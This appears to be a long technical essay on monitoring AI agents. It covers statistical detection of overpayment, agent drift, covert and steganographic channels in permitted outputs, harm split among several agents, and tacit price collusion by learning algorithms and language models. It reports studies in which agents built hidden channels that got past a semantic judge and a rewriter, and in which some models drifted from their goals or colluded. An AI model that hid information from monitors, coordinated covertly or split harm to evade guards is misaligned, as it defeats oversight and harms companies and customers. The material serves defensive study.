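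The excess then shows up only in the average. Suppose the company knows the average price under careful buying, and individual prices vary around it with a standard deviation of s. A standard deviation is a measure of typical spread. The average of n prices varies much less, with a standard error of s/√n. If the agent adds an excess of d to each price, the average moves by d. For the excess to reach z standard errors,

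d ≥ zs/√n, and therefore n ≥ (zs/d)².

The loss by that point is n × d, or about

z²s²/d.

This table uses a standard deviation of $100, a threshold of three standard errors and 50 deliveries a day.

| Excess per delivery | Deliveries before detection | Working days | Loss before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 225 | 4.5 | $4,500 |
| $10 | 900 | 18 | $9,000 |
| $5 | 3,600 | 72 | $18,000 |
| $1 | 90,000 | 1,800 | $90,000 |

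Halving the excess quadruples the number of deliveries needed to detect it. Each delivery costs half as much extra, so the total loss doubles. The smallest excess takes more than seven years to detect. These figures are approximate because, with random variation, the average has only about a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold at the stated number of deliveries.

It is also optimistic to assume that the company knows the correct average. If it estimates the average from 900 past deliveries, that estimate has its own standard error of $3.33. An excess below $10 then never reaches three standard errors, however long the company waits. If the agent was already overpaying during those 900 deliveries, the comparison doesn't reveal the excess.

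Reducing the variation is much more effective than waiting for more deliveries. If the company compares each price with other quotes for the same route and weight, the standard deviation might fall from $100 to $20. An excess of $10 per delivery would then be detectable after 36 deliveries and a loss of $360, compared with 900 deliveries and $9,000. If the company can check against an exact invoice total, there is no variation, so one payment is enough to detect an excess.

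### The cumulative-sum test

The calculation above assumes that the company starts counting when the overpayment starts, but in practice it doesn't know when that will be. If it averages over all past deliveries, a long period of good prices will hide a recent change. If it averages over only the last few, it can't tell small overpayments from normal price variation.

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a test for this problem, now called the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM. For each new price xₜ, a program updates a running sum:

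Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k), starting from S₀ = 0.

Here μ is the normal average and k is a small allowance. The program raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. While prices are normal, the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero. Once the average rises more than k above μ, the sum tends to grow. The sum can never fall below zero, so months of low prices do not delay a later alarm.

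A company that wants to detect an excess of $20 would typically set k to half that, or $10. The threshold then determines the number of false alarms and the delay. These figures use a standard approximation for prices that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100, again with 50 deliveries a day.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Deliveries before detection | Loss before detection |
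|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 1 month | 114 | $2,300 |
| $2,700 | 13 months | 232 | $4,600 |
| $3,800 | 10 years | 342 | $6,800 |

Reducing false alarms from one in 13 months to one in ten years delays detection by another 110 deliveries. This is a fairly good trade-off because, in general, the threshold needs to grow only with the logarithm of the desired time between false alarms (*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026), and the delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold (*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, 2025). Real prices include a few very large amounts, which cause extra false alarms, so a company should set the threshold from its own records.

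*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes lower bounds on the delay for any detector. CUSUM approaches these bounds when false alarms are very rare, so no other test can do much better under that condition. The paper used a version of CUSUM to find where a language model's text begins to contain made-up content. Among the cases it caught, the test needed 11 to 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 31 for a method that judged each token separately. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens, so performance in practice can be far from the bound.

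Dubey's statistical monitor uses CUSUM to add up prediction errors over a whole agent run. The errors come from a small network that learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's text, tool use and timing. Slow drift can escape a monitor with a short memory because each step remains easy to predict from the one before.

Such a monitor needs enough steps after the first error to detect a failure, and it needs a good baseline. On 1,882 recorded runs from another project, it caught 51% of the failures that had at least nine steps left after the first error, and none of those with three or fewer. Most failures ended within three steps of the first error, so it caught only about 5% overall. In a separate test, Dubey calibrated the monitor on one language model and applied it to another doing the same task. It raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, but worked well again after recalibration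 on the second model. A company that replaces its agent's model would therefore have to collect new healthy runs before it could rely on the alarms.

### Gradual drift in long-running agents

Some of the most alarming figures about drift come from simulations rather than real agents. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success for affected systems. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a model in which behaviour diverges significantly after about 1,000 interactions, a figure it treats as an order-of-magnitude estimate. These projections depend on the simulations' assumptions, so measurements on actual language models are better evidence.

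Documents clearly deteriorate as models make successive edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of instructions that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into categories and then merging it again in date order. A perfect editor would return the original document, so the original serves as a correct answer, which ordinary editing tasks lack. After each pair, a program compared the result with the original.

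| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

The models tested were leading ones in early 2026, and later ones may do better. Short tests were a poor guide to long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of document content after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 preserved 48% and Kimi K2.5 64%. Laban and colleagues found that the errors were sparse but severe, so a single document degrades less smoothly than the average suggests.

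An execution guard that checks whether an agent may edit a file would allow all of these edits. It could catch some of the damage by checking quantities that should stay the same after an edit. For example, splitting a ledger into categories should not change the sum of its entries. This check would detect most missing payments, but not a payment in the wrong category.

Code quality is harder to check, because a program that passes its tests may still be difficult to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models by having them extend their own code as requirements changed. Erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex, rose in 77% of runs. The agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 human-written projects, and its erosion grew five times as fast per stage. Instructions to write cleaner code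 lowered the starting level of erosion but did not slow its growth.

A guard could compute this measure after each change and enforce a limit on it. But somebody would have to choose the limit, and a difficult problem may need a complex function. The comparison with human projects shows roughly what is normal, but not the correct limit for any particular program.

Some agents keep to their goals under pressure but drift after reading the history of an agent that drifted. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models as managers of a simulated investment fund. The models were told to maximise profit, then received messages pressing them to lower emissions instead. The older GPT-4o-mini gradually moved money into the wrong stocks, while newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and could see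 its history, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Replacing a drifting agent may therefore not solve the problem if its successor reads the same history.

Menon and colleagues could measure this drift because the simulation labels every stock by the goal it serves. A guard could also use these labels to prevent the drift, by capping the share of the fund in stocks that serve the other goal, but most tasks have no such labels.

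*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, 2026) presents a monitor that aims to track drift across an agent's steps. A language model describes each step in a structured form, and fixed rules update a running record of whether the agent still has the role, goal and evidence that the user authorised. On tasks from computer use, finance and healthcare, the monitor detected drift better than the rule-based and judge-based methods adapted for comparison. The fixed rules always produce the same record from the same descriptions, but the monitor can miss drift if the language model misreads a step.

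## Information hidden in permitted outputs

An email can reveal a secret without mentioning it or saying anything false. Suppose the accounts-payable agent writes to suppliers about their payments and can also read the prices the company pays their competitors. It has eight equally polite ways to confirm a payment. If its choice of wording depends on a competitor's price, a supplier who knows the pattern learns something about that price from a routine email.

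### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can let someone else's program work on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to storage that the owner later reads. It could hide the data in a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive. Or it could use what Lampson called a covert channel, which was not intended to carry information at all. For example, it could vary how heavily it loads the computer while another program measures the slowdown. People now often use the term more broadly, for any way of passing information through a medium not meant to carry that information, including odd amounts on a bill.

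If the customer knows only roughly what the service should cost and would accept any bill from $100.00 to $100.99, the program can leak information about the data to its owner by choosing among 100 amounts. Billing in whole dollars would remove that choice. Lampson expected that a restricted format would still allow a leak of between a few bits and tens of bits. To eliminate the leak, he proposed "masking," in which the customer determines the bill and the service can only accept or refuse the job. Industrial purchase orders work this way, since the vendor publishes its prices and the buyer computes the total.

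Lampson also required that the program keep no memory between jobs, and that any untrusted program it calls run under the same restrictions. He doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system. He noted that a program that does its job badly gives the customer wrong results as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

### The prisoners' problem

Steganography means hiding a message inside one that looks innocent. Unlike encryption, it conceals the message's existence as well as its content. In 1983, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the standard version of the problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden carries and reads their letters, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look harmless.

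A country that hosts monitoring equipment under a nuclear test ban wants to verify that the equipment transmits only the agreed data. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how a message can carry information that the host's check misses. Suppose each message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever form arrives and finds only the agreed data, but the receiver learns one more bit from which form the sender used.

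A guard that reads an agent's emails is in the same position as the host. The hidden information lies in which acceptable message the agent sends, so reading any one message more closely may not reveal it.

### Noninterference

The strictest requirement against such leaks is noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe it as the condition that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. For the accounts-payable agent, the secret inputs are the competitors' prices, and the observers are the suppliers. If the system is deterministic and T is the set of all its possible traces, the condition is

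for every trace t in T, there is a trace t′ in T with no secret inputs in which outsiders observe exactly what they observe in t.

Checking the condition requires the second trace. Suppose two agents can confirm payments with either "paid" or "sent". Agent A always writes "paid". Agent B writes "paid" if the competitor's price is below $50 and "sent" otherwise. When the price is $40, both agents read the same price and write the same word, so their traces are identical, but only agent A complies. With no price to read, agent B would write only one of the two words, so its traces with the other word have no counterpart. A rule that checks a single trace must give both agents the same verdict, which is why noninterference is a hyperproperty.

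It is also too strict for much ordinary work. If a supplier offers paper at $60 and the agent declines because a competitor charges $50, the refusal reveals something about the competitor's price. A company that wants its agent to use such information has to accept some leakage and limit the amount.

### Counting the bits

A free choice among k equally acceptable options can carry up to log₂ k bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Over n messages, the limit is

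n × log₂ k.

Eight wordings give 3 bits per email, so 200 emails could carry 600 bits. That is more than enough for a 256-bit encryption key.

The agent can also hide information in the timing and order of its actions. If it can send each email at any minute of an eight-hour day, the timing can carry another log₂ 480, or about 8.9 bits, three times as much as the wording. If it can pay 20 invoices in any order, the order can carry up to log₂(20!), or about 61 bits.

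These are upper limits, because the receiver may misread the signal. If the receiver gets a one-bit signal wrong with probability p, its capacity falls to

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At an error rate of 45%, each message carries about 0.007 bits, so sending a 256-bit key takes about 35,000 messages. Lampson similarly pointed out that if a program affects system load at all, a suitable code can transmit information reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

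None of the three checks in the accounts-payable guard catches this. The sequencing check passes because each email follows a completed payment. The ceiling check counts each email as one, whichever of the eight wordings it uses. The replay check passes because each of the 200 authorisations is used only once. Letting the guard read the emails would not change the verdicts, because a rule that allows all eight wordings allows any sequence of them.

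A cap on the number of outputs still limits how much information can leave. If the guard allows 20 emails a day and the agent can choose only the wording, which carries at most 3 bits per email, then at most 60 bits can leave each day.

| Secret | Size | Emails needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the company plans to drop a supplier | 1 bit | 1 | First day |
| A price in whole dollars, up to $1,000 | 10 bits | 4 | First day |
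| An encryption key | 256 bits | 86 | 5 days |
| A one-megabyte customer file | 8 million bits | 2.7 million | 365 years |

The ceiling protects the customer file very well but does not protect the first two secrets. The company can protect the key by replacing it every day, because at most 60 bits of each key can then leak, and the other 196 are too many to guess. Limiting the length of each email also helps, since a short text usually has fewer acceptable versions.

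### Whether fewer bits mean less harm

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how many bits a sender can leak does not necessarily limit the harm if the sender can reason about the data. An ordinary program does not judge which part of a record would be most damaging to leak, but a capable agent could identify the most important fact, such as whether a customer is likely to default on a loan, and use the whole channel to send it. The receiver has to know which question the bits answer, but the two sides need not discuss this if the same question is obviously important to both.

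On this argument, a small leak implies small harm only if the sender is not strategic, the two parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of that fact (the average number of bits needed to convey it). A ceiling on capacity can meet the last condition for the customer file, where the harm is spread over millions of bits, but not for the plan to drop a supplier, because the choice between two acceptable wordings of a single email is enough to convey it.

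Schroeder de Witt answers the possible objection that this is just efficient compression by arguing that the danger lies in what the sender chooses to preserve. The bound remains correct, but a company should not read it as a limit on losses.

### How detectable a hidden message is

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how easily an observer can detect steganography. Let P(x) be the probability of text x in ordinary output, and Q(x) its probability when the output carries hidden information. The measure is the relative entropy, or divergence, between the two:

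KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. D is then also 0, so by the observation limit no test that reads only the texts can do better than chance. This can happen when ordinary output already varies at random and the choices that carry the secret occur with the same frequencies as that variation.

A small positive divergence gives the observer a chance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, links it to the total variation distance D:

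D ≤ √(KL × ln 2 / 2).

For independent messages, the divergences add up. This table assumes a divergence of 0.001 bits per message.

| Messages | Total divergence | Lowest sum of error rates that the inequality permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 bits | 98% |
| 200 | 0.2 bits | 74% |
| 2,000 | 2 bits | 17% |

A real test may do worse than these figures, because it also requires knowledge of P. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that classical detection looks for deviations from a known reference. A company rarely has such a reference for an agent's free text, because the right wording depends on the task.

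### What current models can do

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) found that the models of the time had limited steganographic abilities, though GPT-4 was much better than its predecessors. By September 2026, *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren et al., 2026) had shown pairs of agents developing a hidden channel during a task, without being trained to do so or given a code to start from.

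In the main experiment, an agent at a security company knew which of four network connections was malicious. It had to summarise a public report for a customer's agent while keeping this finding confidential. A semantic judge checked each summary before delivery, with instructions to block unsupported claims and apparent disclosures, including coded ones. The customer's agent then chose a connection to block, and both agents learned whether the choice was right.

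After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents identified the malicious connection in 98.8% of final checks across ten games, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The judge approved every final summary. Without its history of earlier rounds, the receiver was only 26.2% accurate on the same summaries, so it had learned to interpret this sender's wording from experience that the judge didn't have.

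GPT-5.6 Sol was the receiver and the judge in every game, while the sender varied.

| Sending model | Final summaries allowed by the judge | Correct choices by the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 3.8% |

Blocked summaries count as failures, which is why Sonnet's result is below chance. Opus established a channel in three of its ten games. The team scored whenever the receiver blocked the right connection, so the experiment rewarded the leak. An agent with nothing to gain from revealing a secret might behave differently, but shared goals and feedback on results are common when agents work together.

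*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with coding tools can already build hidden channels that a monitor cannot detect from the agents' messages alone. The main obstacle was getting two agents to settle on exactly the same scheme without discussing it. Dineen and colleagues' results suggest that repeated feedback can overcome this obstacle, at least for a two-bit secret.

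### Defences that reduce capacity

Some defences leave less room for hidden information, while others only help a company notice it.

| Defence | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output formats | Reduce capacity | Unusual questions wait for a person |
| Fewer free choices | Reduce capacity | Delay and lost flexibility |
| Rewriting by a separate system | Reduces capacity, at best to what the meaning can carry | Factual errors and an extra model call |
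| Keeping secrets from agents that send messages | Removes the channel for those secrets | Those agents cannot use the secrets in their work |
| Statistical tests | Only detect | False alarms and the need for a reference |

For payment confirmations, a fixed format works well. An ordinary program can fill in the invoice number, amount and date from the finance system and send the email after every payment. This is Lampson's masking, because the agent no longer chooses anything about the email. The template can't answer unusual questions from suppliers, so somebody has to handle those separately.

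The supplier also learns when the money arrives. If the agent can pay on any of 20 working days, its choice of day can carry 4.3 bits of information per invoice. The company can remove this choice by paying every invoice on its due date, but then loses discounts for early payment.

An agent limited to a menu of approved sentences can still pass hidden information through which sentence it chooses. In a simpler experiment, Dineen and colleagues let the sender choose only among four ready-made summaries of the same report. After 24 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents recovered a secret with four possible values 95% of the time. A choice among four sentences can carry two bits, so a format has to remove the choice to close this channel.

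Rewriting is meant to remove choices of wording while keeping the content. An ideal rewriter would take only the meaning M from the original and produce a new text Y from it. Y can then contain no more information about the secret than M does, so

information about the secret in Y ≤ H(M),

where H(M) is the entropy of the meaning. Suppose an agent can mention any one of four true facts in any of eight wordings. The original can carry 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Ideal rewriting removes the three bits in the wording and leaves the two in the choice of fact. Motwani and colleagues therefore considered rewriting insufficient by itself, and added that it often makes agents worse at their tasks. If the supplier's question has one correct answer and the agent may say nothing else, the meaning leaves no choice and the bound is zero.

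A real rewriter may not remove all the hidden information. Dineen and colleagues had a separate GPT-5.6 Sol agent rewrite the final summaries from the ten games, and accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. If errors fall evenly on the three wrong answers, the information per message fell from about 1.9 bits to about 0.14. But when the rewriter worked from the first round, the agents learned to communicate through it. Three such games ended at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% accuracy, or about 0.8 to 1.3 bits per message, compared with 100% in matched games without rewriting. Three games is a small sample, but the results suggest that a company should test a rewriter on agents that have had time to adapt to it.

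Some rewrites also changed the facts. In one case, logs that were available became logs under active review. The researchers judged that in 28 of 160 cases, the original summary stayed within the public report and the rewrite preserved its facts. Among these 28, correct answers fell from 28 to 12, so factual errors were not the only cause of the lost accuracy.

The most reliable defence is to keep the secret away from the agent that writes the messages. If the agent that emails suppliers never receives competitors' prices, directly or through another agent, its emails cannot depend on them, and noninterference holds for those prices. The agent often needs a result that depends on them, such as whether to accept an offer. Another agent can compare the prices and pass on only a yes or no, which limits the leak to one bit per offer, and a guard can count those bits. The separation fails if the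 two agents share a folder or a memory. In a larger system, labels that follow secret data can help maintain the separation. The drawback is that the agent emailing suppliers can no longer use a competitor's price to negotiate.

Another possible defense is to clear the receiver's memory. In the main experiment, the receiver's accuracy fell to near chance without its history. Clearing only the older part did not work, since the latest eight rounds were enough for 95.6% accuracy. In one game with Opus as sender, the receiver identified 13 of 16 findings with no history. The messages also still carry the information after the memory is cleared. In the experiment with ready-made summaries, a decoder that the researchers fitted to later messages read the round-four messages better than the receiver had at the time.

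A company should therefore measure what the best possible reader could learn. For K equally likely secrets, Dineen and colleagues compute that reader's accuracy as

V = (1/K) Σₘ maxₛ q(m | s),

where q(m | s) is the probability that the sender writes message m when the secret is s. The reader picks the secret that makes the message most likely. If V equals 1/K, the message gives no advantage over guessing. A company can estimate V for a short menu of messages, but free text has too many possible messages for this to be practical.

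### Tests that only detect

One statistical test compares pairs of runs, as noninterference requires. The company runs the agent with different invented prices and otherwise identical inputs, then compares the emails. A single difference means little, because language models vary their wording even when the inputs are identical. If changing the price raises the use of one wording from 12.5% to 17.5%, the difference reaches three standard errors only after about 900 runs with each price. The test also covers only the secrets and situations that the company thought to vary.

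Another approach uses probes, which are tests applied to a model's internal activity. In *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), researchers trained models from five base models to hide 32-bit secrets in their text. Average losses on standard benchmarks were between 0.8% and 6.4%, so a decline in ability would have been a poor warning sign. At least one of two types of probe detected every model, with the threshold set at a 5% false-positive rate. At that rate, checking 1,000 harmless messages would produce about 50 false alarms. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which providers of hosted models generally don't give. The result may not carry over to agents with no special training in hiding information, such as those in the experiments by Dineen and colleagues.

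*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* proposes a test that doesn't need a reference for what ordinary text looks like. The test compares how useful a message is to its receiver with how useful it is to a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If the receiver gains much more, the message probably carries something the trusted agent cannot read. This can work even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text, because the difference appears in what the receiver does.

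The gap between 98.8% with the receiver's history and 26.2% without it is one such difference. To measure it, Dineen and colleagues needed a copy of the receiver and the correct answers. A company can arrange both for its own agents, but not for an outside supplier's. After a leak to a supplier, the company may notice only that the supplier's next offers are suspiciously close to a competitor's price.

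## Harm divided among several agents

Suppose the company replaces its single accounts-payable agent with twenty copies, one for each office, and gives each copy its own guard to enforce the $5,000 daily ceiling. Together the agents can now pay out $100,000 a day, although the company still wants to spend at most $5,000. The combined trace can break the company's policy even when each agent's trace complies with the rule its guard checks.

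If sᵢ is the amount that agent i has spent today, the guards enforce

sᵢ ≤ 5,000 for each agent i,

while the company wants

s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₀ ≤ 5,000.

Lowering each ceiling to $250 would keep the total within the limit, but then no agent could pay a $300 invoice, even on a day when the other nineteen spend nothing. With a shared ledger, all twenty guards reserve money from one counter, as Schrock requires of servers that share a budget, so any agent can pay the $300 if enough of the company's limit remains. But every payment then depends on reaching the ledger, and one malfunctioning agent can use up the whole budget. Also giving each agent a smaller ceiling of its own limits the second problem.

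Checks on the order of events can also need a joint record. If one agent approves invoices and another pays them, the paying agent's own trace contains no approvals, so a guard that requires approval before payment would block every payment if it read only that trace. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps one graph of events for all the agents in a system. The graph places one event before another if the same agent produced both in that order, or if a message or tool result connects them. Other events count as concurrent, because agents working in parallel may have no meaningful single order. A rule can then deny a payment unless another agent's approval comes before it. The monitor's guarantee assumes that the record of who did what is correct.

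### Which agents belong together

The company can set up a shared ledger because it issued all twenty agents' credentials, but an outsider often can't tell whom an agent works for. Suppose a wholesaler limits each customer to $5,000 of a scarce product per day, and twenty agents place orders from twenty accounts. The agents might work for twenty small shops or one large buyer, and the requests can look the same either way.

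If the wholesaler links only 15 of a buyer's 20 agents and treats the other five as separate customers, the buyer can still order $30,000 worth. If it wrongly links two independent shops, perhaps because they rent the same cloud server, one shop's order uses up the other's allowance. The wholesaler can ask for something that is costly to duplicate, such as a company registration, but this adds paperwork for honest customers. The wholesaler also has to decide whether a corporate group with twenty registered subsidiaries is one customer or twenty.

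Monitors that look for attacks can also miss harm divided among several agents. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites an experiment in which Makins and colleagues split an attack among several instances of a model. Monitors that checked one instance at a time missed the attack unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

### Splitting, messages and tacit coordination

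Agents can produce a joint harm in three ways, which leave different evidence in a joint record.

| Form | Example | Evidence in a complete joint record |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a task | Twenty agents each spend $5,000 | Every part, so a rule can add them up |
| Coordinating by messages | Two bidders' agents arrange which of them will win a contract | The messages, though their meaning may be hard to detect |
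| Tacit coordination | Two sellers' agents keep prices high because each expects a price cut to bring retaliation | Only the prices |

Harm can be divided among agents that have no information about each other and no common plan. If all twenty accounts-payable agents act on the forged email about Harrow Paper's bank account because they are copies with the same weakness, the company makes twenty wrong payments. A limit on the agents' combined payments to any newly changed account would reduce the loss.

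If agents coordinate by messages, the record has to include every channel they use. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, mention a recent incident in which sandboxed agents created channels that nobody had intended or monitored, and used them to coordinate attacks on third parties. A monitored channel can also carry hidden information. Agents can also coordinate through truthful statements that anyone can read, so checking messages for falsehoods and hidden codes doesn't rule out coordination.

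Tacit coordination is the hardest form for a guard to detect because the agents exchange no messages for it to check. The best evidence that software can learn it comes from pricing experiments.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make. They set their prices at the same time in each period, and each customer then buys from one of them or buys nothing. Firm 1's share of the customers is

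x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1), where xᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ))

and pᵢ is firm i's price. The 2 represents the quality of the products, and the 4 represents how strongly customers react to price differences.

The researchers compared the algorithms' prices with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more in a given period if it alone changes its price. The monopoly price maximizes the two firms' combined profit. With 100 potential customers, the formula gives these profits per period.

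| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| Firm 1 cuts its price to $1.66, firm 2 stays at $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

A firm that cuts its price from the monopoly level gains about $7 in one period. If its rival retaliates and both end up at the competitive price, the firm then loses about $11 in every later period. High prices can therefore be stable without any agreement, as long as each firm expects retaliation and cares enough about future profit.

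The algorithms used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each of 15 prices, for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the firms could have charged in the previous period. After charging price p in situation s, the algorithm updated one entry:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × best Q in the next situation].

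Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. The algorithms first chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They had no instruction to collude and no way to communicate.

On a scale where competitive profit is 0% and monopoly profit is 100%, the algorithms' profits averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings. The setting the researchers studied most closely gave 85%, or about $32 per firm in the table above. The figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

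Calvano and colleagues point out that high prices alone don't prove collusion, since a badly trained algorithm might have missed a profitable price cut. So they forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, then let both algorithms return to their learned strategies. The other algorithm cut its price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. When prices started at $1.78, for example, the other algorithm's next price was about $1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. This retaliation made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

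Two further results suggest that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. After a small forced cut, both set prices even lower before returning to the high price. A system that was only settling back after a disturbance would be unlikely to do this. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered much less, the profit figure fell from 85% to 16%.

A guard in front of either algorithm would receive one ordinary price at a time. It could enforce a ceiling of $1.47 only if someone had calculated the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand that real companies can only estimate.

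### Language models as price setters

With typical settings, the Q-learning algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle on a strategy, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day. Critics also objected that competitors could exploit such algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models, which come already trained, would also keep prices high.

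Two agents built on GPT-4 competed in the same simulated market for 300 periods. In each period, each agent received its unit cost, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself the period before. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't suggest cooperating with the competitor or mention that the competitor was a program.

The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The first told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the second told it that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were substantially higher with the first prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. An auditor would have found no instruction to collude in either prompt.

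The agents' notes provide some evidence of the mechanism. Fish and colleagues reset runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so such notes can affect pricing. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original notes mentioned price wars, so explicit worries about them probably explain only part of the result. The price histories also fit a pattern of punishment, because agents tended to respond to a competitor's price cut by charging less for several periods, though the effect gradually weakened.

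In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main findings also hold for GPT-5.2, for firms with different pricing agents, and for markets with random variation. These results answer the objection about slow learning and make it less likely that the original result was specific to one early model.

### From simulations to real markets

Real markets may still be less favourable to tacit coordination than these simulations, in which a few firms face each other for a long time and see every price immediately. When Calvano and colleagues let one firm enter and leave at random, the profit figure fell below 60% and punishments became mild. Negotiated discounts would make price cuts harder to notice, and large customers could bargain or switch to a new supplier.

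Some evidence comes from actual prices. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. They had to infer which stations used the software from changes in pricing. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, which found that markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. Weaker competition could explain this, but so could software that better estimates what customers will pay. The experiments are good evidence that pricing agents can coordinate tacitly, but they don't show how much this raises prices in practice.

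### Auditing a group's actions

An auditor can measure how far a group departs from its intended goal if someone has specified that goal exactly. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, did this with teams of language-model agents that divided up software tasks, scheduled meetings or managed patients in hospitals. They calculated each agent's regret, which is the additional reward that the agent could have earned by choosing differently while all the others' choices stayed the same:

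regret = best reward available − reward received.

They then subtracted the average regret inside a suspected group from the average regret outside it. A positive difference, which they call coalition advantage, means the group did better than the other agents relative to the options available. Separately, a language model rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

In the main test, two members of each team received a private channel but no instruction to misuse it. Coalition advantage rose for 11 of 19 models compared with teams without the channel, while the rating of the messages rose by at least one point for only 2. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, each measure rose for 15 models.

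The count of 11 is weak evidence by itself. If the channel had no effect and a rise was as likely as a fall, 11 or more of 19 models would show a rise about 32% of the time. Some of the behaviour also looks harmless. In one message that the researchers present as unprompted collusion, an agent names the task it is taking and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra channel.

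In further tests, monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion. A company could use both measures for its own agents. The audit requires a known goal and list of suspects, so it would be much harder to apply to competing sellers, who have no common goal to measure against.

### Probes on internal activity

Rose and colleagues instead looked for collusion in the models' internal activity. Their benchmark, NARCBench, includes 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. In half the runs, two members talk privately, then try to steer the vote towards the worse option without revealing that they are coordinating. A probe scores how closely each agent's internal activity resembles a colluder's. Five methods then assess the group as a whole, for example by taking the highest score or comparing the two highest with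 the two lowest.

The reported measure is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the committee tasks, all four models tested reached 1.00. The probes also transferred well to a blackjack game in which one agent hid the card count in ordinary conversation. The best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on that game.

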